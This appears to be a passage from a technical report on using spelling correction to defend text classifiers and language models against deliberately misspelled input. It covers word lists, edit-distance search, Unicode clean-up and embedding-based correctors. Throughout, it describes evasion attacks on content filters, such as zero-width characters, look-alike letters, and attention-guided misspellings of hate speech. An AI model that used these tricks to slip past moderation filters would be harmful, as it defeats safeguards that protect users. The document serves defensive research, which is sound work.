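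The two findings are compatible. Peterson estimated how many typing errors would go undetected, treating every possible edit as equally likely. Damerau and Mays counted how often the added words occurred as correct words and as errors in real text, where most words are spelled correctly. For accidental errors, their count is closer to what an operator needs. However, it covers only one increase in list size, and the next 10,000 or 100,000 words may not bring the same benefit. Later work by Mitton and colleagues qualifies it further, since a rare word that resembles a common one, such as "abut", causes more trouble than an equally rare word that doesn't.

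The case for a long list is stronger for an automatic corrector than for the spellcheckers these researchers had in mind. A spellchecker's user can ignore a false alarm, but an automatic corrector changes the word and may leave no trace of the original. If the corrector misses a real-word error, the language model may still recover the intended word from the rest of the sentence. Recent evidence on this is mixed. Sound-alike words did little harm in the Japanese tests, but writing "weak" for "week" misled some of the models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained.

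The case for a long list is weaker when there are attackers. The ratio of 59 to 1 depends on errors being rare and accidental, whereas an attacker can always look for an edit that produces a listed word. Each word added to the list can only increase the number of such edits. A spam filter may therefore need a shorter list than a help desk that receives mostly accidental typing errors.

### Rival candidates

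A longer list also gives the corrector more words to choose between. Kukich gives the example of "ater", which could stand for "after", "later", "alter", "water" or "ate". Mitton, in *Spellcheckers*, recalls that the word processor WordPerfect 5.1 offered 69 suggestions for "cort" (in "I've cort a cold"), including "corf" and "scirrhoid" but not "caught". A person can ignore bad suggestions, but an automatic corrector has to pick one word, so each obscure word in the list gives it another way to pick wrongly.

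One way to limit this is to keep two lists, a long one for accepting words and a shorter one for replacements. The corrector would then leave "scirrhoid" alone if a doctor typed it, but would never replace another word with it. This makes sense because someone who types a rare word exactly probably meant it, while someone who types "cort" probably meant a common word. None of the studies discussed here tests the use of two lists on a language model. Having two lists also does not help with "abut", which the longer list would still accept when the writer meant "about".

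### Where the words come from

Two lists of the same size can cover very different words. The simplest source is the downstream model's training set, which Khan and colleagues used. They thought a full word list would do better but did not test one. Using the training set may do little harm to a small classifier trained from scratch, because the classifier has learned nothing about words outside that set. But a large language model has learned from far more text than any one task provides, so limiting the list to the task's training set would remove many words the model could have used. The training set may also contain misspellings, which the corrector would accept.

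A full dictionary contains few misspellings but covers real text less well than its size suggests. The first version of spell looked words up in a desk dictionary. According to McIlroy, switching to an unabridged dictionary hardly improved coverage of everyday documents, and its obscure entries, such as "yor" and "curn", often matched mistyped short words.

Dictionaries leave out many kinds of words that appear in ordinary text. Kukich cites a comparison by Walker and Amsler (1986) between a Merriam-Webster dictionary and eight million words of *New York Times* text. Nearly two-thirds of the distinct words in the newspaper text were not in the dictionary, and 61% of the dictionary's words did not occur in the newspaper text. In a sample of the words missing from the dictionary, a quarter were inflected forms such as plurals, a quarter were proper nouns, a sixth were hyphenated forms and a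 twelfth were misspellings.

Those shares count each distinct word once, and the gap is much smaller in running text, where common words recur. In another study that Kukich describes, Sampson (1989) checked a dictionary with over 68,000 inflected forms against about 50,000 words of written English and found that it lacked about 3% of them. Over half of the distinct missing words were proper names or adjectives formed from names. But even a 3% gap matters for an automatic corrector. If missing words occurred independently, about 46% of 20-word messages would contain at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰), and a corrector without a backoff would change all of those messages.

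A frequency-ranked list instead contains the most common words in a large body of text, including names and new words that dictionaries lack. It also picks up frequent misspellings. A list built from the British National Corpus with a low enough frequency cut-off would contain "calender", which occurs there only as an error. Raising the cut-off helps. *Building a Lemmatizer and a Spell-checker for Sorani Kurdish* (2018) reports better correction after low-frequency items were removed from corpus data.

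Combining the two kinds of source works better than using either alone. McIlroy compared a million words of running text with an unabridged dictionary, using the text to show which words were current and the dictionary to show which were valid. He added common surnames, place names and similar groups separately. The resulting list had only about 24,000 words, yet the checker flagged fewer correctly spelled words with it than with a standard dictionary three times as large. *Tweaking the AtD Spellchecker* describes a similar approach for a later checker, After the Deadline. Its list consists of the 161,879 words from several published lists that also occurred at least once in a collection of books, Wikipedia articles and blog posts.

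Even very large general lists need additions for specialised text. *Improving the quality of Persian clinical text* (2024) starts from a general Persian list of 1,095,959 terms with no specialised medical vocabulary. To correct ultrasound reports, the paper adds a second dictionary built from the reports themselves. The additions can be small. McIlroy added about 550 words for one department, about 2% of the list, including "quicksort", "opcode" and the names of frequently cited authors.

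For most systems, the sensible starting point is a general word list checked against real text, with terms added from the system's own subject. This list will still leave out rare names and new terms, which need some other protection.

### Languages whose words no list can hold

Deorowicz and Ciura note that word lists for highly inflected languages typically contain millions of entries, and that some languages form new words so freely that no list could include them all. In those languages, the closed-vocabulary assumption fails for any finite list.

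German compound nouns are written as single words. "Katzenfutterdose", a tin of cat food, joins the words for cats, food and tin. 10,000 nouns can form 100 million pairs, and although most would be odd, a writer may need any that make sense. If a compound isn't on the list, the corrector looks for the nearest word that is, which may have quite a different meaning.

Finnish and Turkish add endings where English uses separate words. Finnish "talossani" ("in my house") comes from "talo" ("house"), and Turkish "evlerimizde" ("in our houses") consists of "ev" (house), "-ler" (plural), "-imiz" (our) and "-de" (in). A Turkish noun can be singular or plural, with no possessor or one of six, in any of six cases, which gives up to 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 forms. A list of 20,000 nouns would therefore need up to about 1.7 million forms, and further endings can follow. If a list has "talossa" ("in the house")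 but not "talossani", the corrector may replace "talossani" with "talossa", which removes "my" and leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

Splitting compounds lets the corrector accept a word if it consists of listed words, with linking letters where the language requires them. It can also limit a correction to one part of the word. In "Katzenfuterdose" the first and last parts are on the list, so only "futer" needs correcting, to "futter". But splitting creates new real-word errors. A typo can turn "Bürotisch" (office desk) into "Bürofisch" (office fish), which no dictionary would contain, but the corrector accepts it because it splits into two listed words.

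The splitting rules must also limit which words can combine. In a 40,000-word collection of typed conversations that Kukich studied, 13% of the errors that did not produce a valid word came from running words together, as in "ofthe". A corrector that accepted any two listed words joined without a space would miss these errors.

A program can handle inflected forms by stripping their endings and looking up the stem. English spellcheckers used this method to save memory. McIlroy wrote rules for about 30 suffixes and 40 prefixes, which let the 25,500 uncapitalised words on the list cover 47,000 of the 68,000 in a Webster's dictionary. The rules also accepted misspellings such as "thier", which could pass as "thy" plus "-er". McIlroy added a stop list of about 1,300 false forms to block them, which suggests that such rules need a lot of checking even in English.

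Recognising a form is easier than producing the right replacement. Mitton points out that adding affixes freely to a stem can generate words that do not exist, such as "undoubting". A corrector that works with stems therefore needs rules for which endings each stem can take, and it must search for the nearest string that those rules allow. Stemming mistakes also carry over to the correction. *Building a Lemmatizer and a Spell-checker for Sorani Kurdish* describes a program that assigned wrong stems to some words, which in several cases led to a wrong correction, including for the word meaning "homeland".

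### Measuring the candidate lists

An operator can compare lists before building the rest of the corrector, using a sample of recent text from the system's real users. None of this text should have been used to build the lists. The sample should go through the same preparation as live input, including the treatment of capitals, hyphens and apostrophes, because a mismatch can make ordinary words look missing from a list.

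For each list V, a program collects the words in the sample that are not in V. A person then marks which of them are legitimate, since some will be errors. The share to compare is

m(V) = legitimate words missing from V / all legitimate words in the sample

Both counts should include repeats, so that a product name customers use every day counts for more than one that appears once. For a language with compounds or rich inflection, a word counts as missing only if the splitter or the analysis of endings also fails to recognise it. A sample of 10,000 words is enough to measure a rate of 1% to within a few tenths of a percentage point, though the error will be larger if a few names account for most of the missing words.

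The second quantity is u(V), the share of misspellings that are in V. It is best estimated from a set of real user errors with the intended words marked. Otherwise, the operator can add realistic typing errors to correct text and count how many of the altered words are in V. Running text gives short, common words their proper weight, as Peterson's later estimates did.

If a share e of all words is misspelled, moving to a longer list avoids (1 − e) × (fall in m) false corrections per word and misses e × (rise in u) more errors. Suppose a longer list lowers m from 2.0% to 1.5% and raises u from 10% to 13%, and 2% of words are misspelled. In 1,000 words, the longer list avoids about 4.9 false corrections and misses 0.6 more errors. It is better unless a missed error does more than about eight times as much harm as a false correction. If the two do equal harm, the shorter list is better only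 when more than about 14% of words are misspelled.

This calculation assumes that errors are accidental, and it ignores cases where a misspelling is equally close to two or more words in the list. The operator can count these cases for each list. After choosing a list, the operator can use the same sample to find which of its rare words occur mostly as errors. "Calender" can then be removed if the corrector reliably changes it to "calendar", but "abut" should stay in a list for a firm of surveyors, who are likely to mean "abut" rather than "about".

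## Correcting by edit distance

With a word list in place, a corrector based on edit distance goes through these steps:

1. Convert disguised and invisible characters to ordinary ones.
2. Split the text into words.
3. Set aside links, numbers and codes.
4. Look up each remaining word in the reference vocabulary and keep it if it is there.
5. For an unlisted word, collect the listed words within one or two edits.
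6. Rank these candidates.
7. Replace the word with the best candidate, or leave it alone if none is good enough.

Correction has to start by removing invisible characters. One inside "form" makes the lookup fail, and each one counts as an edit. Three of them put the word three edits away from its own entry in the word list, which is further than most correctors search.

### Cleaning up characters

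Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. Some characters look the same but have different numbers, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". Others, called zero-width characters, take up no space on the screen. A word altered with either kind of character still looks ordinary to a reader but doesn't match any entry in a word list.

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, describe the Adversarial Text Normalizer, a clean-up program built at Meta that needs no training. It uses fixed tables to turn look-alike characters and decorative fonts into plain letters. To handle punctuation inserted inside words, it splits the text at spaces and counts the marks within each word, ignoring those at either end. If a word has too many marks and doesn't resemble a web address, the program replaces them with spaces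 and joins the resulting single letters back together. It also restores words from a list of offensive terms when someone has masked their inner letters with symbols, as in "k!ll".

Bitton and colleagues tested the program on 4,120 examples with five hate-speech classifiers, whose training already included examples people had written to fool such systems. The table gives the classifiers' average scores.

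| Change to the text | Without clean-up | With clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Spaces inside words | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Symbols and digits for letters ("Th!s") | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typing errors | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The program restored almost the whole score when a table could exactly reverse the change. It recovered much less when punctuation or spaces had broken up words, and nothing for typing errors, which it doesn't try to correct. Those would have to be handled by a spelling corrector.

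Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write hateful messages that would get past the classifiers, and gave them the program's code halfway through. On the 98 resulting messages, clean-up raised the average score only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the messages used typing errors or symbols in place of letters, which the program does not change.

Clean-up can also make false corrections. A table that turns "é" into "e" also turns "résumé" into "resume", and one that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would ruin a message in Russian. The tests covered only English. A system with users in several languages could limit the conversion to words that mix alphabets, since honest writers rarely produce them.

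### Splitting the text into words

The simplest splitter cuts text at spaces, which leaves the comma attached in "frm,". The program therefore has to strip punctuation from both ends of each word before the lookup and restore it afterwards. SymSpell, a free spelling library, also expects its word list and input in lower case, according to its documentation (Garbe (2025), in *symspell_rs*), so a corrector built on it has to record that "Frm" began with a capital and restore it.

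A corrector should skip web addresses, order numbers and program code, because replacing them with the nearest word would corrupt them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* that Google's corrector has a list of items it must never change, including numbers, punctuation and single-letter words.

Misplaced spaces cause more trouble. A splitter divides "th elove" into two words, neither of which is in the dictionary, and the nearest dictionary word to each may have nothing to do with "the love". SymSpell has a slower mode that also tries joining neighbouring words and splitting single ones, so it can turn "oflast jear" into "of last year". Garbe reports that this mode takes about 0.2 milliseconds a word on one core of a 2012 laptop, compared with 0.033 for looking up single words. Even the slower mode takes far less time than a language model takes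 to answer. A later section covers attacks on the splitting step.

### Filling in the distance table

To find how far "frm" is from "forum", the program fills in a table of Levenshtein distances with the rule from the first section. Each cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1, the cell to the left plus 1, and the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the row's letter differs from the column's.

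| | (empty) | f | o | r | u | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **f** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **r** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **m** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "r" and column "r" copies the 1 from the diagonal cell because the letters match. This 1 is the single insertion that turns "fr" into "for". The last cell gives the distance between the whole words, which is 2 because "o" and "u" are missing.

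Damerau-Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two adjacent letters as one edit, which adds an option when filling in each cell. If the last two letters of one string are the last two of the other in reverse order, the cell may also take the value two rows up and two columns to the left, plus 1. Under plain Levenshtein distance, "the" is two edits from "teh", while "ten", "tea" and "tech" are one edit away, so a corrector that always picks the nearest word gets this very common typo wrong. When a swap counts as one edit, "the" is as close as the others, and the corrector can use word frequency to choose it.

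A substitution can also count as either 1 or 2 in the edit distance. The lecture slides *CMPT 413 Computational Linguistics* (Sarkar, 2008) give both versions, with the second treating a substitution as a deletion plus an insertion. The second version favours candidates that keep all the typed letters. It would move "arm" and "fry" to distance 2 from "frm" and leave "form" and "farm" at distance 1.

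### Generating candidates

A corrector could fill in such a table for every word on its list, but with 100,000 words that means millions of cells for each misspelling. It could instead generate every variant one edit away from the typed word and keep those on the list. A word of n letters has 54n + 25 variants, counted much as Peterson did but with an alphabet of 26 letters. A five-letter word has 295 and "frm" has 187. These figures include repeats, since replacing "f" with "f" changes nothing, and inserting an "r" before or after the existing "r" gives the same string. Without repeats, "frm" has 181 variants. Only a few are words: "form", "from", "farm" and "firm", plus some shorter ones such as "arm", "fro" and "fry" if the list has them.

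Checking 181 strings is quick, but "forum" is two edits away. Reaching it means applying every edit again to each of the 181 strings, which gives about 39,000. The developer of After the Deadline found that generating these strings was the slowest part of the checker, slower than looking words up or sorting the suggestions. In the developer's tests, the right word was within two edits of the error 96% of the time and exactly three edits away another 1.5%, so searching beyond two edits gains little on ordinary typing errors.

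### Searching a long list quickly

A deletion index does most of this computation in advance. A program takes each listed word, deletes letters from it in every possible way up to the chosen distance, and files the word under each shortened string. With a limit of one deletion, it files "form" under itself and under "orm", "frm", "fom" and "for". It also files "from", "farm" and "firm" under "frm".

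To correct "frm", the corrector looks it up in the index and finds all four words at once. It also looks up the typed word's own deletions, "rm", "fm" and "fr". These catch substitutions, because "fry" and "frm" both become "fr" without their last letter. Swaps work the same way, because "form" and "from" both become "frm" without the "o". The corrector only deletes letters, so the size of the alphabet doesn't matter, which is a great advantage in Chinese.

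A shared deletion doesn't prove that two words are close enough. "Stop" and "tops" both give "top", but they are two edits apart. So the corrector still calculates the exact distance, but only for the few words that the index returns.

Garbe counts about three million possible misspellings of a five-letter word within three edits, but only 25 strings (5 + 10 + 10) that result from deleting one, two or three of its letters. The index takes extra memory, since it may hold 25 entries for a single five-letter word and more for longer ones.

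A tree over distances, or BK-tree, needs much less memory. The program puts one word at the root, say "calendar", and sorts every other word into branches by its distance from the root. It then divides each branch the same way around a word from that branch. The search relies on the triangle inequality, which here means that changing one word into another by way of a third can't take fewer edits than changing it directly. Since "frm" is 8 edits from "calendar", any word within one edit of "frm" must be 7, 8 or 9 edits from "calendar". The program can skip the other branches, including the one with "calender".

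The saving shrinks as the search distance grows, because more branches qualify. Garbe, who developed SymSpell, measured it as 1,870 times faster than a BK-tree with 500,000 words and up to three edits, though three edits is a hard case for the tree. The simple swap rule given above can break the triangle inequality, so a BK-tree that uses it may miss some words. For example, the rule puts "ca" one edit from "ac" and "ac" one edit from "abc", but "ca" three edits from "abc".

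After the Deadline stores its word list in a trie, a tree that holds words letter by letter so that words with the same beginning share a path. This lets the program drop a candidate spelling as soon as no listed word starts with its opening letters. If no listed word begins with "frx", for example, the program skips every string that does.

These methods find the same candidates when they use the same distance and limit, so the choice between them affects speed and memory but not accuracy. An existing library is usually enough for searching a list of ordinary size within two edits.

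### Choosing between words at the same distance

Suppose the list contains the five words below and the message reads "Please sign the frm".

| Candidate | Letters missing from "frm" | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| form | o | 1 |
| from | o | 1 |
| farm | a | 1 |
| firm | i | 1 |
| forum | o, u | 2 |

Four words tie, so distance alone can't decide. A corrector without a further rule would take whichever of them came first in its list.

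The noisy-channel rule is the standard way to break such ties. It treats the typed string x as a word w that something distorted on its way from the writer to the page, and looks for the w that is most probable given x. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

P(w | x) = P(x | w) P(w) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every candidate word w, so the corrector only needs to find the w that maximises P(w) × P(x | w). P(w) is how common the word is, and P(x | w) is how likely someone who meant w is to type x.

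Suppose that a million words of ordinary text contain "from" 4,000 times, "form" 200 times, "firm" 100 times and "farm" 60 times, and that writers are equally likely to drop the vowel from each. The probability that a writer who typed "frm" meant "from" is then 4,000 / 4,360, or about 92%, so the rule chooses "from". This is right for most instances of "frm" but wrong whenever the writer meant another word, as when "Please sign the frm" becomes "Please sign the from".

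Correction based on word frequency is less reliable against deliberate attacks. Misspelling "from" rarely changes a classification, so an attacker has little reason to do it, and Pruthi and colleagues excluded function words from their attacks. In a deliberately altered text, "frm" is therefore more likely to stand for "form", "firm" or "farm", but a corrector that relies on ordinary word frequencies will choose "from". Lowering the frequencies of function words would help against attackers but make the corrector worse at fixing accidental typos.

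The other factor, P(x | w), can also break a tie. Jurafsky and Martin explain how to estimate it from a collection of misspellings and their corrections. For a missing letter, the program counts how often people typed only the first letter of a pair and divides by how often the pair occurs. The probability of typing "frm" for "from" depends on how often people type "r" for "ro", while the probability of typing "frm" for "form" depends on how often they type "f" for "fo". Kernighan, Church and Gale estimated P(x | w) without a list of corrections. They started with all errors equally likely, ran the corrector on a set of misspellings, recounted the errors from its answers and repeated the process.

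Jurafsky and Martin work through the string "acress", using Kernighan's error counts and word frequencies from 404 million words of American English.

| Candidate | Error | P(x given w) | P(w) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | "e" for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | missing "t" | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres | extra "s" (two ways) | 0.0000321 and 0.0000342 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 each |
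| access | "r" for "c" | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |
| caress | swapped "c" and "a" | 0.00000164 | 0.0000017 | 0.0028 |
| cress | extra "a" | 0.00000144 | 0.000000544 | 0.00078 |

The rule chooses "across", but the writer meant "actress", in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress". The two scores are almost equal because someone who means "actress" is about 13 times as likely to type "acress" as someone who means "across", but "across" is about 13 times as common as "actress". The words on either side would show which word was meant, and a later section explains how a corrector can use them.

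Even without context, an operator can adjust how much word frequency counts relative to error probability. Jurafsky and Martin describe correctors that raise P(w) to a power λ, which the operator tunes on sample errors. With λ at one half, "actress" would win here. "Frm" would still become "from" in the earlier example, because the candidates there were assumed to have equal error probabilities and differed only in frequency.

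Many ready-made correctors use a cruder rule. By default, SymSpell ranks candidates by edit distance and uses frequency only to break ties, so it would never correct "frm" to "forum" if "form" was also a candidate. The noisy-channel rule can choose "forum", but it penalises the second missing letter. If the probability of dropping a letter is one in a thousand, "forum" would have to be about a thousand times as common as "form" to be chosen.

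The last step is to decide whether to use the best candidate. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a corrector which always picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with more common ones. More conservative systems replace a word only if the candidate's score exceeds the original word's by a set margin.

### Early tests of ready-made spellcheckers

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first tests of a spellchecker as a defence against misspellings chosen to fool a classifier. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, they put a free Python autocorrector in front of a small neural network that sorted news articles into four topics. The network classified 88.45% of unaltered articles correctly. The table gives its accuracy under six versions of their attack, DeepWordBug, and the share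 of the lost accuracy that correction recovered.

| Edit to each chosen word | Attacked | Attacked, then corrected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter added | 12.28% | 82.07% | 92% |
| Two letters swapped | 14.77% | 77.34% | 85% |
| One letter replaced | 12.28% | 74.85% | 82% |
| One letter deleted | 14.06% | 62.43% | 65% |
| Two letters replaced | 11.90% | 54.54% | 56% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.25% | 33.67% | 26% |

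Deletions are harder to correct than insertions because they remove information and leave a shorter string, which usually has more neighbours on the list. An inserted letter leaves the whole word in place. Two deletions are worse than one because the right word may no longer be among the nearest. When "forum" is cut to "frm", for example, four other words are closer than the original. This probably explains why accuracy after two deletions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

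The attack was severe, allowing up to 30 edits in articles that averaged about 41 words. The network was also unusually easy to disrupt because it replaced every word outside its dictionary with the same "unknown" marker, so a single wrong letter erased the whole word. Current models split an unfamiliar word into pieces and retain some information about it. Both the damage and the recovery in this test are therefore likely to be larger than they would be with a current model.

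Gao and colleagues object that correcting a deliberate misspelling removes evidence that a message is suspicious, which matters especially for spam filters. In the emails they studied, 70% of the words outside the network's dictionary were in spam. An operator can keep this evidence by giving the filter a count of the words the corrector changed.

Another attack from 2018, Li, Ji and colleagues' *TextBugger*, was a harder test because it chose among several kinds of edit. For each important word, it tried inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike or one from a neighbouring key, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. It kept the change that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The researchers attacked services that detect abusive comments, then ran the altered comments through Microsoft's context-aware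 spellchecker and measured the attack's success rate.

| Service or model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| IBM classifier | 61.8% | 14.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% |

The spelling checker prevented more than a third of the successful attacks on each service and about three-quarters of those on IBM's. The effect was larger on film reviews, where the attacks' success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and to 32.2% against Microsoft's.

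Word replacements were the hardest change to undo. The checker reversed fewer than 10% of them, as expected, since "silly" in place of "foolish" contains no spelling error. The checker also repaired fewer than 40% of the swaps in comments aimed at Perspective and Aylien, although a swap is a single edit under Damerau-Levenshtein distance. Li and colleagues don't explain this, but many of the altered words were obscene, and a commercial checker may avoid suggesting such words. A corrector for an abuse filter therefore needs a reference vocabulary that contains the words the filter is meant to detect.

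In both studies, the attacker altered the text without knowing it would be corrected, so the results likely overstate how well correction protects against an attacker who does know. Neither study reported accuracy on clean text after correction.

A more recent test suggests that a corrector of this kind can do harm. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) used pyspellchecker, a Python library that looks for words within two edits and picks the most frequent, to correct text before passing it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. On 508 school algebra problems, the model scored 95.7% with clean text and 89.2% with character errors. Running the checker on the text with errors lowered the score further. The paper's explanation is that the checker replaced words essential to the problem with unrelated dictionary words and couldn't handle symbols used in place of letters. With a language model prompted to correct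 the text instead, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 94.7%.

Character errors reduced accuracy less in somewhat newer models than in GPT-3.5-turbo, which dates from before 2024, so a corrector had less to recover. On about 250 harder maths questions, the errors lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 74.0% to 57.9%, but GPT-4o's only from 79.5% to 79.1% and o3-mini's from 85.4% to 84.7%. With so few questions, the two smaller drops could be due to chance.

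## Correcting by embedding similarity

A corrector can also measure closeness with embeddings. It embeds the unrecognised word, compares the result with the embedding of every word in the reference vocabulary, and picks the word with the highest cosine similarity. Whether that is the intended word depends on what the embeddings encode, and the best-known ones encode meaning.

### Why embeddings of meaning correct spelling badly

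Models such as Word2Vec and GloVe learn a word's embedding from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up close together, and these are often opposites. Standard models place "hot" near "cold", for example, because "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" differ by only one word (*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026). *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "west" first among GloVe's nearest neighbours of "east", and both "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the top five for "expensive". A corrector that replaced a word with one of these neighbours could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

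Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted trained word embeddings to separate opposites, pushing 12,802 pairs of antonyms apart and pulling 31,828 pairs of synonyms together. Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This is better for judging meaning, but a spelling corrector needs "expensive" to be close to "expensiv", and pulling synonyms together doesn't achieve that.

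A misspelling may also have no embedding. Word2Vec stores one for each word that occurs often enough in its training text, and "doctro" probably doesn't. *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) adds that most misspellings that do have an embedding are too rare for it to be informative. Common deliberate respellings are an exception. Sperduti and Moreo cite a study in which Word2Vec's method handled stretched words such as "sooorry" well.

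Facebook's fastText builds a word's embedding by adding up the embeddings of the letter sequences in it, typically three to six letters long, so it can compute an embedding for any string, even one missing from its vocabulary. "Doctro" shares "doc", "oct" and "doct" with "doctor", which makes their embeddings more similar. But the sequences that affect a fastText embedding most are usually stems and endings, and Edizel and colleagues expected a typo inside one of these to distort the embedding substantially.

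The embedding tables inside language models aren't much better for this purpose. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, examined six models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters and found that about half of a test word's nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, all five nearest neighbours of "run" were such variants, including "Run" and ".run". A corrector that ignores capitals and strips punctuation already treats these as the same word.

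### Building embeddings from spelling

Edizel and colleagues trained fastText on a second task alongside its usual one. The quantity that training minimises is

L = (1 − α) L_FT + α (|T| / |M|) L_SC

L_FT is fastText's ordinary loss, which is low when a word's embedding predicts the words around it. L_SC is low when the embeddings of a misspelling's letter sequences sum to a vector close to the embedding of the correct word and far from those of randomly chosen words. T is the training text and M is the list of misspellings with their corrections. The ratio of their sizes keeps the larger one from dominating, and α sets the weight of spelling relative to meaning. To produce M, the team estimated error probabilities from corrections that Facebook users had made to their own search queries, then used those probabilities to generate about 20 million misspellings.

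With a higher α, the correct word appeared more often among the nearest neighbours of 5,910 misspellings from real use. But the embeddings captured meaning less well, scoring lower on analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to Germany". Part-of-speech labelling showed the same trade-off. With 10% of the training words and all of the test words misspelled, the F1 score rose from 65.7 with plain fastText to 68.9 at α = 0.05, then fell to 61.4 at α = 0.99. On correctly spelled text, the score barely fell at α = 0.05 but dropped by more than three points at α = 0.99.

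*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes another method, which links a word to its misspelling through the strings they share after each loses a letter. Deleting the "e" from either "friend" or "freind" gives "frind", and the model is trained to predict the words around "friend" from all such shortened strings. The weakness is that deleting the "r" from "friend" gives "fiend", a different word whose embedding then also moves towards that of "friend".

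Shravan computes spelling-based embeddings with a fixed formula instead of learning them. The formula records which character is at each position. For two words of L characters that differ in k places, the cosine similarity is (L − k) / L, so "separate" and "seperate" score 0.88. The method works poorly when a letter is added near the beginning, because every later letter moves to a new position. "Ddoctor" matches "doctor" only in its first letter and scores 0.15.

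It also gives "realize" and "realise" the same score as "compute" and "commute", 0.86, because each pair differs in one letter out of seven. Spelling alone doesn't show that only the first pair are variants of the same word.

### The German hate-speech defence, line by line

Khan and colleagues used learned spelling-based embeddings to protect two German hate-speech classifiers. Their corrector works as follows:

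1. Take every word in the classifier's training set as the reference vocabulary.
2. Compute and store an embedding for each of these words.
3. Split the incoming message into words.
4. Compute the embedding of each word in the message.
5. Calculate its cosine similarity to every stored embedding and find the highest, s.
6. If s is at least 0.7 and below 1, replace the word with the vocabulary word that scored s. Otherwise leave it alone.

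The upper limit protects words in the vocabulary, because each has a similarity of 1 to itself. If rounding turns this 1 into 0.9999999, the corrector harmlessly replaces the word with itself. The lower limit provides a backoff by leaving a word as typed if it has no neighbour with a similarity of 0.7 or above, even though the design assumes a closed vocabulary.

*BERT Probe* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022), a later paper that presents the software, describes the same defence as replacing every unlisted word with its closest neighbour, and doesn't mention a minimum similarity. That version would replace any name or compound missing from the training set, however dissimilar its closest neighbour. Anyone who reuses the software should check which rule it applies.

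The embeddings come from a modified Sentence-BERT. The original passes two sentences through identical copies of a network, which is trained so that the cosine similarity of the two outputs matches a label for how similar the sentences are. Khan and colleagues instead used pairs of words, each a correct word and a misspelling, entered as sequences of characters. They based the label on the Levenshtein distance between the two words, but don't give the formula for converting one to the other.

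The pairs came from Mitton's *Birkbeck spelling error corpus*, a collection of English errors. Birkbeck's *Corpora of misspellings for download* describes a file drawn from it, with 36,133 misspellings of 6,136 words by British and American writers. Most were originally handwritten, and many came from schoolchildren and adult literacy students. The network therefore learned from the misspellings of people who didn't know how to spell an English word, and then had to correct neighbouring-key errors in German. Some of what it learned probably carries over, since the two languages share letters, but English pairs teach it little about "ä", "ß" or long compounds.

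The training pairs also included no examples of two similar, correctly spelled words whose embeddings had to stay apart, because every pair contained a misspelling.

It is unclear what the network adds to edit distance, because Khan and colleagues did not run an edit-distance corrector for comparison. The network's labels came from Levenshtein distance, which a computer can calculate exactly with the table in the previous section. However, a network can learn more than its labels contain, and embeddings are convenient to search.

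### What the defence achieved

The team trained its classifiers, which were versions of the German BERT model GBERT, on two public datasets. HASOC 2019 supplied 3,054 training posts and 850 test posts, and GermEval 2021 supplied 2,594 training posts and 944 test posts. The white-box attack used the classifier's attention scores, which indicate how much weight the network gives each word, to choose which words to alter first. It then made the kinds of edit that Pruthi and colleagues had defined. The attack could misspell many words in a single post, and one published example has ten.

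| | HASOC 2019 | GermEval 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any attack | 84% | 69% |
| Attack success, no defence | 73.1% | 93.5% |
| Attack success with the corrector | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Attack success with an abstaining classifier | 1% | 11.1% |

Khan and colleagues also tested an abstaining classifier as an alternative to the corrector. They generated altered posts, gave them a third label, "abstain", and trained the classifier on these together with normal posts. On HASOC it stopped nearly every attack. But when it abstains, somebody has to decide what happens to the post. If unjudged posts are published, an attacker can succeed by making the classifier abstain. The corrector was meant to avoid this by always letting the classifier give an answer.

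The large falls in attack success don't show how accurate the classifiers were on clean posts after correction, so they can hide the harm done by false corrections. If the HASOC classifier's clean accuracy had stayed at 84%, it would have been right on about 76% of posts under attack (0.84 × 0.905), compared with about 23% without a defence. If false corrections had lowered its clean accuracy to 74%, the same attack success rate would mean it was right on only 67%.

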